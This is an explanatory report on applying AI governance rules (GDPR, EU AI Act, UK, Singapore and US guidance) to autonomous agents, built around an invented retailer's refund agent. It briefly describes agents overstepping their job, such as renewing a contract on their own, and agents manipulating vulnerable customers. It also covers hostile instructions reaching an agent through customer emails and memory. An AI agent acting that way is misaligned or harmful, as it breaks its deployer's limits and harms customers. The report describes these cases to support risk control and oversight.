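# Applying baseline AI governance requirements to autonomous agents

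## What AI agents are and what the baseline requirements ask

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal, using tools, with limited human involvement. Businesses use agents to answer customers, do legal research and write software. Any organisation that deploys AI of any kind already faces requirements, some legal and some voluntary, on privacy, transparency, explainability and safety. Most of them took shape around simpler systems, which produce a score, a label or some text and then stop. To apply them to an agent, an organisation has to work out which can stay as they are, which need adapting, and which no longer work when software acts on its own.

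Agents are already common among organisations that work closely with AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a reporting scheme for organisations that develop or use advanced AI. In the latest reports, summarised in the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (1 December 2026), 26 of 31 organisations build or deploy agents. The scheme attracts AI developers, so the share among ordinary firms is probably lower.

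This report will return to an invented but realistic example. A retailer selling in the EU and the UK uses an agent to handle 1,000 complaints a day. A vendor built the agent on a model owned by a third company. The agent reads orders, emails customers, pays refunds and remembers past cases. At about 12 actions per complaint, it takes about 12,000 actions a day. Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The agent finds the order, emails to ask for a photograph, reads the reply, checks how similar complaints ended, pays the refund, confirms it by email and stores a note for next time.

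### The parts of an agent

Experts have not agreed on a definition of an agent. The most useful breakdown for a deployer is the list of eight parts in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), now in version 1.5.

Three parts of an AI agent also appear in a simple chatbot. The model, usually a large language model, interprets input and generates output. The instructions, written in ordinary language, describe the model's role and how it should behave. Memory is information that the agent stores and reuses, within one task or across tasks.

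Three more components allow a system to take actions as well as give answers. Planning is the model's ability to set out the steps a task needs. Tools are the functions an agent uses to read from or act on another system, such as a database query or a payment, and one agent can serve as a tool for another. Protocols are standard ways for agents to communicate with tools and with each other, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools.

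The remaining two limit and track what the agent does. Controls include access limits, guardrails (automatic checks on the agent's actions before, during or after they happen) and requirements for human approval. Logging and monitoring record the agent's actions and decisions so that people can review them later.

In the retailer's case, one company owns the model, the vendor assembled the rest, and the tools access the retailer's own order, email and payment systems. This division matters because the risks enter through different parts. IMDA regards the risks as familiar because agents inherit ordinary software vulnerabilities and the known faults of language models, including hallucination, where a model produces false information as if it were true. A chatbot would only report a hallucinated figure to the user, but an agent can use it as the input to its next step. IMDA's example is a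 supply-chain agent that hallucinates an inventory figure and then reorders far too much or too little stock.

A deployer that examines only the model will therefore miss much of what can go wrong. Even among the organisations that report to the OECD, only eight of the 26 with agents describe risk assessments that cover the tools, data, memory, connections and workflow as well as the model.

### Action-space and autonomy

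Two agents with the same eight parts can differ greatly in what they can do. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach its goal, which depends on its instructions and how closely humans are involved. IMDA illustrates the difference with four versions of a software engineering agent.

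| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees lists of files but needs approval to read a particular one; cannot write to files or reach the web | Browses the web and reads and changes files, but only with human approval at each step, under a fixed procedure, or both |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot change files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases features and fixes independently |

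What an agent is able to change is separate from how much discretion it has. One agent may be able to edit files but need approval for each step, while another may browse files without approval but be unable to edit them. Capability doesn't imply autonomy either. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

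A deployer can shrink an agent's action-space by removing a tool or turning write access into read access, and can reduce its autonomy by writing tighter instructions or requiring human approval. The refund agent's payment tool puts refunds inside its action-space. Whether the agent may pay out £400 without asking anyone is a matter of autonomy, which the retailer can decide without changing the tool. Agents that operate a computer through its screen and browser are harder to confine because they can do nearly anything a person could do at the same machine, so a list of their tools gives little information about their limits.

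Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, similarly distinguish autonomy from what they call efficacy, an agent's causal impact on its environment. Efficacy is slightly broader than action-space because it also includes how much is at stake in that environment. They compare a financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that executes transactions worth millions, though both might run on the same model and reach the same conclusions about the market.

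The adviser that only recommends is the older and more familiar kind of AI. A credit-scoring model, in the textbook arrangement, takes an applicant's details and returns a number, which a loan officer reads before the bank lends or refuses. A chatbot returns paragraphs, and its user reads those before doing anything about them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call such settings "mediated", meaning that people turn the system's outputs into real effects. When the refund agent pays a refund, the money has gone before anyone at the retailer reads a word, unless the retailer has built in an approval. (Their scheme has no obvious place for this case. Its unmediated category covers physical environments, and the refund agent moves money without touching a physical object.)

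### What an ordinary AI deployment has to do

Privacy requirements in Europe come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, reviews the duties the GDPR imposes. An organisation needs a lawful ground for using personal data, should use no more than it needs, and has to tell people what it does with the data. It must also keep records of its processing, respond when people exercise their rights over their data, and build protection into the design. It must assess the impact before any processing that poses a high risk to people. Article 22 adds restrictions on significant decisions that a machine makes alone. Most of these duties are not specific to AI and would apply equally to a spreadsheet of customers.

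Transparency means telling people that an AI system is in use, what it can do and what data it uses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Article 13 of the EU AI Act as a general mandate for transparency and interpretability. The article covers high-risk systems, which carry the Act's most demanding duties, and the information goes first to the deployer, the organisation using the system. For disclosure to the public, the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) gives the example of an online portal telling users that they are talking to a chatbot and not a human agent. PDPC also suggests telling consumers how an AI decision may affect them and whether it can be reversed.

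Explainability is the ability to say why a system made a particular decision or took a particular action. PDPC counts an algorithm as explainable if someone can explain how it works and how it arrives at a given prediction. It warns that technical explanations often don't help the person affected understand the decision, and recommends counterfactuals instead. For example, telling a rejected borrower that the bank would have approved the loan if their average debt had been 15% lower is more informative than describing the model's logic. If nobody can explain the model, PDPC's fallback is repeatability, which means evidence that the system consistently gives the same result in the same situation.

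People often confuse transparency with explainability. A bank is being transparent when it tells every applicant that a model will score them, but it hasn't explained a decision until it can tell a rejected applicant why. Likewise, the refund agent could disclose in every email that it is an AI even if the retailer didn't know why it refused a particular customer. Explaining an agent takes more work than explaining a score. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the explanation has to cover the agent's planning, choice of tools and real-world outcomes as well as its outputs.

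The standard reference for safety is the OECD Recommendation on AI, which groups "robustness, security and safety" in one of its five principles. PDPC describes the daily work in more detail. A robust system copes with errors and bad input, so the deployer tests it on foreseeable mistakes and, for riskier features, on deliberate attempts to break it. Test conditions should resemble those where the system will run. PDPC gives the hypothetical example of a warehouse robot that has only encountered people in white lab coats and has learned to avoid the coats rather than people.

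These four requirements depend on human oversight, which gives somebody the power to intervene, and accountability, which makes somebody answer for the result. PDPC describes three degrees of oversight: a human who must approve each decision, a human who supervises and can take over, and no human at all. The choice depends mainly on how likely and how severe the harm would be. For accountability, PDPC would like each deployed model to be owned by a department within the organisation that decides which models go into use. According to the OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, documenting risk decisions at each phase also supports transparency and accountability.

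The GDPR and the AI Act are law, while the OECD principles and both Singapore frameworks are voluntary. Which of them bind a given agent depends on legal classification.

### Four assumptions behind the requirements

The baseline requirements assume that the deployer knows an AI system's purpose in advance, that its behaviour stays stable after release, that a human reviews its outputs before they take effect, and that anyone can identify the responsible party. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) says that the basic concepts of security and privacy, including consent and traceability, developed around "bounded, deterministic, attributable systems". *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) adds the assumption that human operators review a system's outputs.

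Sources disagree about how far agents undermine this picture. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* concludes that they violate the foundations, and that the old concepts need rethinking and not just refinement. IMDA takes the milder view that the existing principles still apply and that organisations need to translate them into practice for agents. The refund agent partly supports both views, because it strains the four assumptions to different degrees.

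Privacy and transparency requirements depend on knowing a system's purpose. Whether data are necessary depends on what they are used for, and a notice to customers can only describe uses that the deployer foresaw. A credit model has one use and a fixed list of inputs, whereas the AEPD notes that a single agent can carry out operations in several different kinds of processing. The refund agent has a clear overall purpose, but it chooses which orders, emails and past cases to read as it works, and its memory carries details from one complaint into the next. Those details may well include health data, for example when a customer returning a mattress mentions a bad back. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives its top severity rating to a similar case, in which an agent recalls an earlier user's health data in a new session. The ratings are illustrative and do not measure how often this happens.

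Safety and explainability depend on stable behaviour. A test before release is informative about later behaviour only if the system keeps behaving as it did in the test. The borrower's counterfactual is true only if the same facts would produce the same answer again. PDPC allowed for imperfect stability by recommending regular tuning and cautioning against models that go on learning after release. But an agent's behaviour can change even when its model is frozen, because its memory fills up and the material it reads varies from case to case. The AEPD lists non-repeatable behaviour among the vulnerabilities that come with autonomy. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* argues that if an agent's obedience to rules shifts with the pressures around it, a benchmark score from a single point in time is insufficient wherever compliance matters.

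Human oversight most obviously depends on a person who can step in between a system's output and its effect, and safety does too whenever a deployer counts on someone catching an error in time. PDPC explicitly allowed for systems with no human in the loop, so the claim that earlier frameworks had only human-reviewed systems in mind goes too far. PDPC's example was Grab, a ride-hailing company that makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute. Grab judged that no human could review so many, and that a poor allocation does little or no harm. The refund agent has some of the same volume problem, but its deployer can't justify skipping human review on the grounds that mistakes do little harm. The agent takes several kinds of action, some of them harmful if wrong, and nobody can unsend an email that went to the wrong customer. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow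 becomes impractical at scale.

Accountability and privacy law both require an identifiable responsible party. Privacy law assigns duties to a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and to any processor that handles the data on the controller's behalf. When a bank builds and runs its own credit model, the bank is the only candidate. The refund agent involves a retailer, a vendor and the company that owns the model, and a wrong payment might trace back to the instructions, a badly built tool or the model's reasoning. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* counts it as a governance failure when an agent does harm and nobody can find a liable party. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in legal liability for agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models. A customer whose refund went to a stranger will complain to the retailer, but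 it is much less clear whether the retailer can recover the loss from the vendor or the model's owner.

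## Finding out which existing rules bind an agent

Neither the EU nor the UK has a law written specifically for AI agents, so a deployer has to work out which general rules cover its agent. It makes sense to start with the broadest rules and move to narrower ones. An organisation operating in the EU would ask whether the agent processes personal data, whether it counts as an AI system, whether the EU AI Act bans what it does, and whether its purpose makes it high-risk. Rules for particular countries and industries come last.

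### Personal data and the definition of an AI system

Data protection law comes first because it applies whatever the technology. If an agent reads or stores anything about identifiable people, the GDPR applies in the EU and a close counterpart applies in the UK. The refund agent handles names, addresses, orders and emails, so the retailer knows the law applies without deciding whether the software is AI. In less obvious cases, a deployer should look at what data the agent can reach as well as what it is meant to use. For example, an agent that manages stock levels processes personal data if it searches a shared drive and opens the staff rota.

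The AI Act applies to AI systems, which Article 3(1) defines broadly. An AI system is machine-based, operates with some autonomy, and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect the physical or digital world. The article lists decisions, recommendations, content and predictions as examples of outputs. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of the Act, concludes that most agents fit this definition. It also notes that the Act covers providers based outside the EU that sell into the EU, and systems whose outputs people use there, so a British retailer with French customers is covered.

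The European Commission, the EU's executive body, takes the same view of the definition in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an official answer to a common question. It says agents are not a separate category under the Act. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, and usually has an interface, which is enough to make the whole an AI system. The rules for AI systems and the rules for general-purpose models then both apply. The Commission says "typically" because the law doesn't define "agent", and it calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

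Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the definition may not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The list of outputs does read as though a system produces something and a person then acts on it. But this matters little for the refund agent, which decides whether to pay and writes emails, because the list includes both decisions and content.

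An AI system may be illegal whatever its risk class. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The Commission singles out harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities as particularly relevant to agents, and adds that developers may need to build in safeguards against them. A retailer that tells its agent to keep refunds low should consider such safeguards, because the agent might find that pressure works best on confused or elderly customers.

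### When an agent's purpose makes it high-risk

Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device or a toy, or because it is itself such a product. It can also be high-risk because its intended use matches a use case listed in Annex III. These use cases fall into eight areas, which the law firm Arthur Cox gives as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system that operates in one of these areas but doesn't match a listed use case isn't high-risk under Annex III.

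An agent's intended use is hard to determine because a vendor could sell the same agent to a retailer to handle complaints and to a hospital to handle admissions. If the vendor's own description determined the intended use, the vendor could avoid the high-risk class by adding a sentence to its terms of service.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, would close off that option. Under paragraph 12, if a provider presents a system as suitable for all kinds of tasks, the system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses unless the provider properly excludes them. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the provider must exclude them "clearly, concretely and coherently" across its documentation, marketing and contracts. A blanket clause prohibiting high-risk uses is not enough if the technical examples show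 customers how to screen CVs. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, calls this an effective presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. It points out that many providers of general-purpose AI openly advertise their products for recruitment and legal research.

A provider isn't answerable for every unexpected use a customer makes of its system. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) notes that reasonably foreseeable misuse is not, in itself, part of a system's intended purpose. If a vendor builds and sells an agent for complaints and rules out recruitment everywhere it describes the product, a customer who uses it for recruitment seems to be misusing it. But the disclaimer seems to have no effect if the vendor's materials invite that use.

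Dividing an agent into smaller parts doesn't avoid the classification either. Arthur Cox explains that the draft treats linked systems as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, and that this extends to agents coordinating their actions towards a high-risk purpose. Human involvement doesn't change the class, because a reviewer doesn't alter what the system is for. (Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from being high-risk.)

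Article 6(3) provides one exception for systems that match an Annex III use case. A provider can declare such a system not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does only limited work, such as performing a narrow procedural task, improving something a human has already finished, detecting patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or preparing for an assessment. Paul Weiss reports that the exception is narrow under the draft. It never covers profiling, which broadly means using personal data to evaluate someone. An agent must also qualify as a whole, even if each component would qualify separately. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

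The guidelines still appear to be drafts. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the consultation ran until 23 June 2026 and that the Commission's original deadline for the guidelines was 2 February. Paul Weiss was still waiting for the final text in late July, and there is no sign that the Commission has adopted it since. A deployer can reasonably plan around the draft but should check for a final version before relying on the draft's wording. Even a final version would give only the Commission's reading of the Act, which a court could disagree with.

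### Which duties already apply

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published on 24 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Much of the rest of the Act already applies.

| Date | What starts to apply | Relevance to the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans | The agent must not manipulate customers or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways |
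| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models | These fall on the company that owns the model |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including Article 50 on transparency | Customers need to know they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of output from generative systems already on sale before August 2026 | The marking duty falls on the system's provider |
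| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses | None for refunds, but they would cover an agent that shortlists job applicants |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products | None |

Providers and deployers must also support AI literacy, meaning that the people who work with a system should understand it well enough to use it properly. The Omnibus softened this duty but kept it, and Paul Weiss advises businesses to record the training they give.

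Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the Act, which is much easier than arguing each point with a regulator. But according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. The new dates will apply whether or not the remaining standards are ready, so a company with a high-risk agent would be unwise to wait for those standards.

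### The refund agent and the recruitment agent

The refund agent is an AI system and processes personal data. It is not connected with a regulated product, so Annex I does not apply. The closest area of Annex III is access to essential services, but the Commission's example there is credit scoring that stops people getting a loan, which is very different from refunding a broken lamp. The agent is therefore not high-risk, and the retailer's main duties under the AI Act are to respect the bans, support AI literacy and make sure customers know they are dealing with AI.

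That answer depends on how the vendor describes its product and how the retailer uses it. If the vendor advertises an agent for "any business workflow" and excludes nothing, the system could be high-risk under the draft guidelines even if the retailer only ever uses it for refunds. Arthur Cox notes that classification doesn't require actual high-risk use. The retailer should therefore read the vendor's instructions, contract and marketing before signing. It should also watch for changes in its own use, since later letting the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments would move it towards credit scoring.

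Suppose the retailer's personnel department wants to use the agent for hiring. The agent would read applications instead of orders, email candidates instead of customers, compare each applicant with past hires and produce a shortlist. It would then be high-risk, because the Commission gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. This is true even though very little of the technology has changed and the tools may be less dangerous now that the agent no longer makes payments.

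Having a recruiter approve every shortlist would not change the agent's risk class. The retailer also could not rely on the Article 6(3) exception for preparatory tasks by arguing that a manager makes the real decision after an interview, because ranking applicants by their suitability is profiling, which removes the exception. If the retailer used one agent to extract qualifications, another to score them and a third to write the rejections, it could not claim that each does something minor, because together they decide who gets an interview.

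A recruitment agent with a narrower task could stay outside the high-risk class. Paul Weiss gives the example of administrative tools that neither limit access to jobs nor cause discrimination. An agent that only books interviews for candidates a recruiter has already chosen would probably fit that description. The retailer would also have to find out whether it became the provider by repurposing the vendor's software, because providers have heavier duties.

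The high-risk duties would apply to the shortlisting agent from 2 December 2027. The retailer could launch it now without meeting them, but the GDPR's restrictions on significant automated decisions would apply from the first applicant. An agent built without considering the later duties might also need rebuilding within a year.

### The UK, Singapore and the United States

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its regulators apply the laws they already enforce. Four of them work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator, and the communications regulator Ofcom. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, covers how existing laws and regulations apply to personal AI agents and how the four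 regulators will coordinate as more people use these agents.

Personal agents act for consumers, whereas the refund agent acts for a business, so the statement matters to the retailer mainly when a customer's own agent sends the complaint. The most useful source on the retailer's side is the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). The CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent's actions just as they are for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. In one of its worked examples, an agent that processes refunds has to respect customers' statutory rights over faulty goods and changes of mind, as well as any more generous terms in the retailer's contracts. If the retailer promises 60 days for returns and the agent applies 30, the retailer could be breaking the law.

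RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out that the CMA's guidance is not legally binding. Businesses must still follow the consumer law it explains, and the CMA says they can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking that law.

Financial services have further rules. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Firms have to work out which of these activities need authorisation. The answer depends on what the agent does, even if the company calls itself a technology provider. Authorised firms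 and their senior managers remain responsible for compliance when they buy the system from someone else, and they have to show that they understand how much autonomy it has and which controls it needs. The FCA also wants firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by a customer's agent. A week later, O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reported that the regulator had outlined good and poor practice and said agents need clear limits.

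An ordinary retailer probably doesn't need FCA authorisation to refund its own customers. But if its agent began offering customers a loan towards a better lamp, that could be credit broking, which the FCA lists as an activity that may require authorisation.

Because Singapore's framework for agents is voluntary, following it doesn't prove compliance with European or British law. It is still useful to a European retailer because it gives practical methods for limiting and supervising agents, and the AI Act mostly leaves the choice of methods to the provider and deployer. A voluntary framework can also become binding by contract, for instance if the retailer makes the vendor promise to follow it.

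The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act. NIST, the federal standards agency, is working on standards for agents, but its guidance is voluntary. The binding rules on automated decisions come mainly from the states. California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant matters such as hiring and lending, and businesses already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Colorado passed a law on AI in similarly important decisions in 2024 but postponed it, so a company operating there should check the current text and start date. Both sets of rules are aimed at decisions such as shortlisting applicants and would probably not cover the retailer's lamp refunds.

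### Whether the existing rules are enough

Regulators generally hold that existing law already covers agents and only needs to be translated into practice. Their best argument is that many of the rules apply to a company's conduct, whatever tools it uses. A customer who is entitled to a refund has the same right whether a clerk or an agent reads the complaint. This approach leaves no gap while legislators catch up, so a company can't claim that no law applies to its agent. Freshfields (2026) reports that the Mills Review, carried out for the FCA, also found the current framework in finance a strong foundation.

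Regulators are less confident that the rules will work without changes. According to Freshfields, the same review predicts growing pressure on several of them, including the regime that makes senior managers personally accountable, and recommends "disciplined and progressive" adaptation. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) summarises an April blog post in which the DRCF said that agents were blurring liability, consent and user control. Firms told the forum that they wanted rules based on outcomes and tied to different levels of autonomy. A regulator can therefore believe that existing law covers agents and still think it needs to change.

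Gardhouse and colleagues argue that interpreting the AI Act for agents won't be enough. In their view, the Act tacitly assumes that a system behaves stably, that a responsible party can be identified, and that someone can define the system's boundaries when it goes into use. The first two assumptions also underlie the baseline requirements. But an agent's risks depend on the tools and data its deployer connects to it, which the model's owner can't fully anticipate. The deployer knows the setting but has less technical knowledge of the model. Enforcement is also divided between national authorities and the Commission's AI Office, which could delay action when an agent causes trouble. They conclude that policymakers need to change course soon.

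The paper's opening example is an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and stocked popular drinks, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Both runs took place in 2025 with models that newer ones have surpassed, so they are weak evidence of how well a current agent would run a shop. They are more useful for showing the law's limits, because a vending machine almost certainly falls outside Annex III, and the Act's accuracy and oversight duties would therefore not have applied however badly Claude performed.

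The draft guidelines answer part of this criticism. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the clarity on general-purpose systems, and the rule that an agent is treated as a whole makes it harder to define its boundaries conveniently. But the guidelines only determine which agents are high-risk. They can't make the duties for high-risk systems fit agents better. Most of the detailed criticism in *Regulating AI Agents* concerns agents that are already high-risk, so that criticism applies more directly to the recruitment agent than to the refund agent.

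*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, like some other research, goes further and calls for rethinking the concepts on which the laws rest. For example, a customer can consent to a use of their data that someone has described to them, but an agent may choose a new use halfway through a task. This is a good reason to doubt that compliance on paper protects people, but it is less help to a deployer deciding what to do, because regulators will enforce the current concept of consent until legislators replace it.

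For now, the regulators' position determines what a deployer must do, but Gardhouse and colleagues have the stronger case on whether that is sufficient. For example, some of the refund agent's actions are irreversible, yet it escapes the Act's strictest duties because handling complaints about lamps is not a listed use. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) describes a joint statement of 16 November by two groups that advise the Commission, one on science and one on ethics. The groups argued that traditional guard rails no longer suffice and called for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. By those criteria, an agent that pays refunds and sends emails without approval could need stronger safeguards even though its purpose is mundane.

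## Setting what the agent may do and what it can reach

The refund agent falls outside the AI Act's high-risk class, so the retailer has to choose most of the agent's limits itself. This is easiest before anyone builds or buys the agent, when the retailer can still decide that it doesn't need one.

### Whether the task needs an agent

IMDA points out that some tasks suit a fixed workflow better than an agent. A fixed workflow is ordinary software that follows steps a developer wrote in advance, so the same input always produces the same result. If every complaint arrived on a form with an order number and a fault chosen from a list, the retailer could automatically refund anything under a set price and send the rest to staff. An agent becomes useful when customers describe problems in their own words and mix the product fault with other details, such as a late delivery.

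The flexibility that lets an agent handle rambling emails can also lead it to act outside its job. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, gives the example of processing invoices. Conventional software stops when it meets something its rules don't cover. An agent might notice that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and try to renew it to keep the invoices moving, even though renewing commits the company to a contract.

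A deployer can combine fixed steps with an agent's judgement, and IMDA says most business systems already do. The AEPD suggests that people could fix the main stages of a task and leave the agent to work out the details of each. In the retailer's case, the model could interpret the complaint and the photograph, while ordinary code checks the purchase date and calculates the amount.

### What raises the risk

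IMDA divides risk into impact (how much harm a failure would do) and likelihood (how probable the failure is), and lists five factors for each.

| Factor | What raises the risk | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | | |
| Domain | Errors are costly, or important processes depend on the agent | Handles money and customers' legal rights |
| Sensitive data | The agent can reach personal or confidential data, especially if it remembers them between sessions | Reads orders and emails and keeps notes on past cases |
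| Access to outside systems | The agent can leak data to other systems or overload them | Emails customers and instructs a payment provider |
| Scope of actions | The agent can change data as well as read them, or has a wide range of tools | Has few tools, but two of them send money and messages |
| Reversibility | Changes are hard to undo or create obligations, such as a contract | Can't easily recover a payment or unsend an email |
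| **Likelihood** | | |
| Autonomy | The agent chooses its own steps | Chooses which records to read and when to pay |
| Task complexity | The task has many steps or needs difficult analysis | Takes about 12 actions per complaint and has to interpret photographs |
| Exposure to outside systems | The agent reads material from people the deployer doesn't control | Reads email from anyone |
| Outside provider | The deployer can see and control less of the agent | Runs on a vendor's software and a third company's model |
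| System complexity | Several agents interact, or outputs feed back into later decisions | Works alone, but its notes influence later cases |

Outside systems appear under both headings because an agent can leak data by sending it to them and pick up hostile instructions by reading material from them.

IMDA doesn't weight the factors, so a deployer can't add them up into a score. The factors are more useful for finding what to change. The retailer can't stop refunds from involving money, but it can remove a tool or shorten the agent's memory. The most worrying combination for the refund agent is that anyone can email it and it can make payments that are hard to recover.

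IMDA also recommends taint tracing, which means mapping every route that untrusted data can take through the system. In the refund agent, text from a customer's email reaches the model, which controls the payment tool. A less obvious route runs through the agent's notes, where the same text could be saved and affect how the agent handles a different customer's complaint a month later.

### Levels of autonomy

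A deployer can adjust an agent's autonomy more finely than any other factor. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al.) defines five levels by the role the user plays.

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can edit the agent's work or take over at any time |
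| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs permission for a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

At the consultant level, the refund agent might ask a clerk whether a crack in a photograph looks like shipping damage. At the approver level, it would decide that itself and ask only for permission to pay the refund.

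IMDA and the AEPD both use a version with four levels: the agent proposes and a human operates; the two collaborate; the agent operates and a human approves; or the agent operates and a human observes. The main difference is that this version has no separate level for consultation. The AEPD's third level in effect covers a human who is consulted or approves, while IMDA's mentions only approval. That loses a useful distinction, because people have to think about a case to give an opinion on it, but may click "yes" without doing so.

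Neither version fits a customer-facing agent perfectly. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in the retailer's case is the customer. Customers shouldn't approve their own refunds, so the retailer should read "user" as its own staff when it chooses a level.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels for agents that companies build in-house and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. Feng and colleagues propose certificates in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or surroundings changed. Even without a certifier, a deployer can apply the same rule by reviewing its decision on autonomy each time someone connects a new tool.

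However, a single level for the whole agent is too crude. The refund agent both looks up orders and sends money, and these actions don't need equal supervision.

### Sorting actions into tiers

Dayos, a business automation company based in Singapore, sorted its own agent's work by type of task. IMDA published the case in its framework, but the account comes from Dayos. The company replaced ServiceNow, a commercial system for managing IT requests, with an agent built on Hero, the platform that Dayos sells. The agent reads every internal IT request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person.

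Before the agent went live, Dayos scored each type of request on three questions:

- How bad would it be if the agent got this wrong?
- Can someone undo the action?
- Is it realistic for a human to review each step?

The scores produced three tiers.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (low severity, fully reversible) | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Proposes a solution and adjusts it until the employee who asked is satisfied; no engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a cross-section of cases biweekly |
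| 30% (moderate severity, partly reversible) | Updates to the chart of accounts, corrections to links between systems, diagnosis of failed connections | Investigates and writes up a proposed fix, which an engineer must approve before anything happens |
| 10% (high severity, hard to reverse) | Releases of live software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing; people do the work |

Dayos reports that it retired the old system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It gives no error rates and doesn't say how often engineers rejected the agent's proposals. The case shows that a company can organise its work this way, but it is weak evidence that Dayos set the right limits on the agent.

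At least one of those lines looks doubtful. Access requests are in the automatic tier and permission changes are in the forbidden one, but granting access usually means changing permissions. Dayos may be distinguishing routine access from sensitive access, but the account doesn't make this clear. Access is also less reversible than it looks, because an administrator can withdraw it in seconds but can't undo the disclosure of a salary list that someone has already read. OpenAI similarly warns that disclosure cannot always be undone, even when reading the data changed nothing in the system.

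The method is still good, and the retailer can apply it to the refund agent. Suppose the retailer decides that a mistaken refund of up to £50 is a small loss.

| Tier | Actions |
|---|---|
| The agent acts alone | Reading the order in question; asking for a photograph; refunding up to £50 to the original card; confirming the refund; storing a short note |
| The agent prepares and a person approves | Refunding more than £50; refusing a refund; sending an email that departs from standard wording |
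| The agent has no access | Paying a different card or account; changing a customer's details; deleting orders; changing its own limits |

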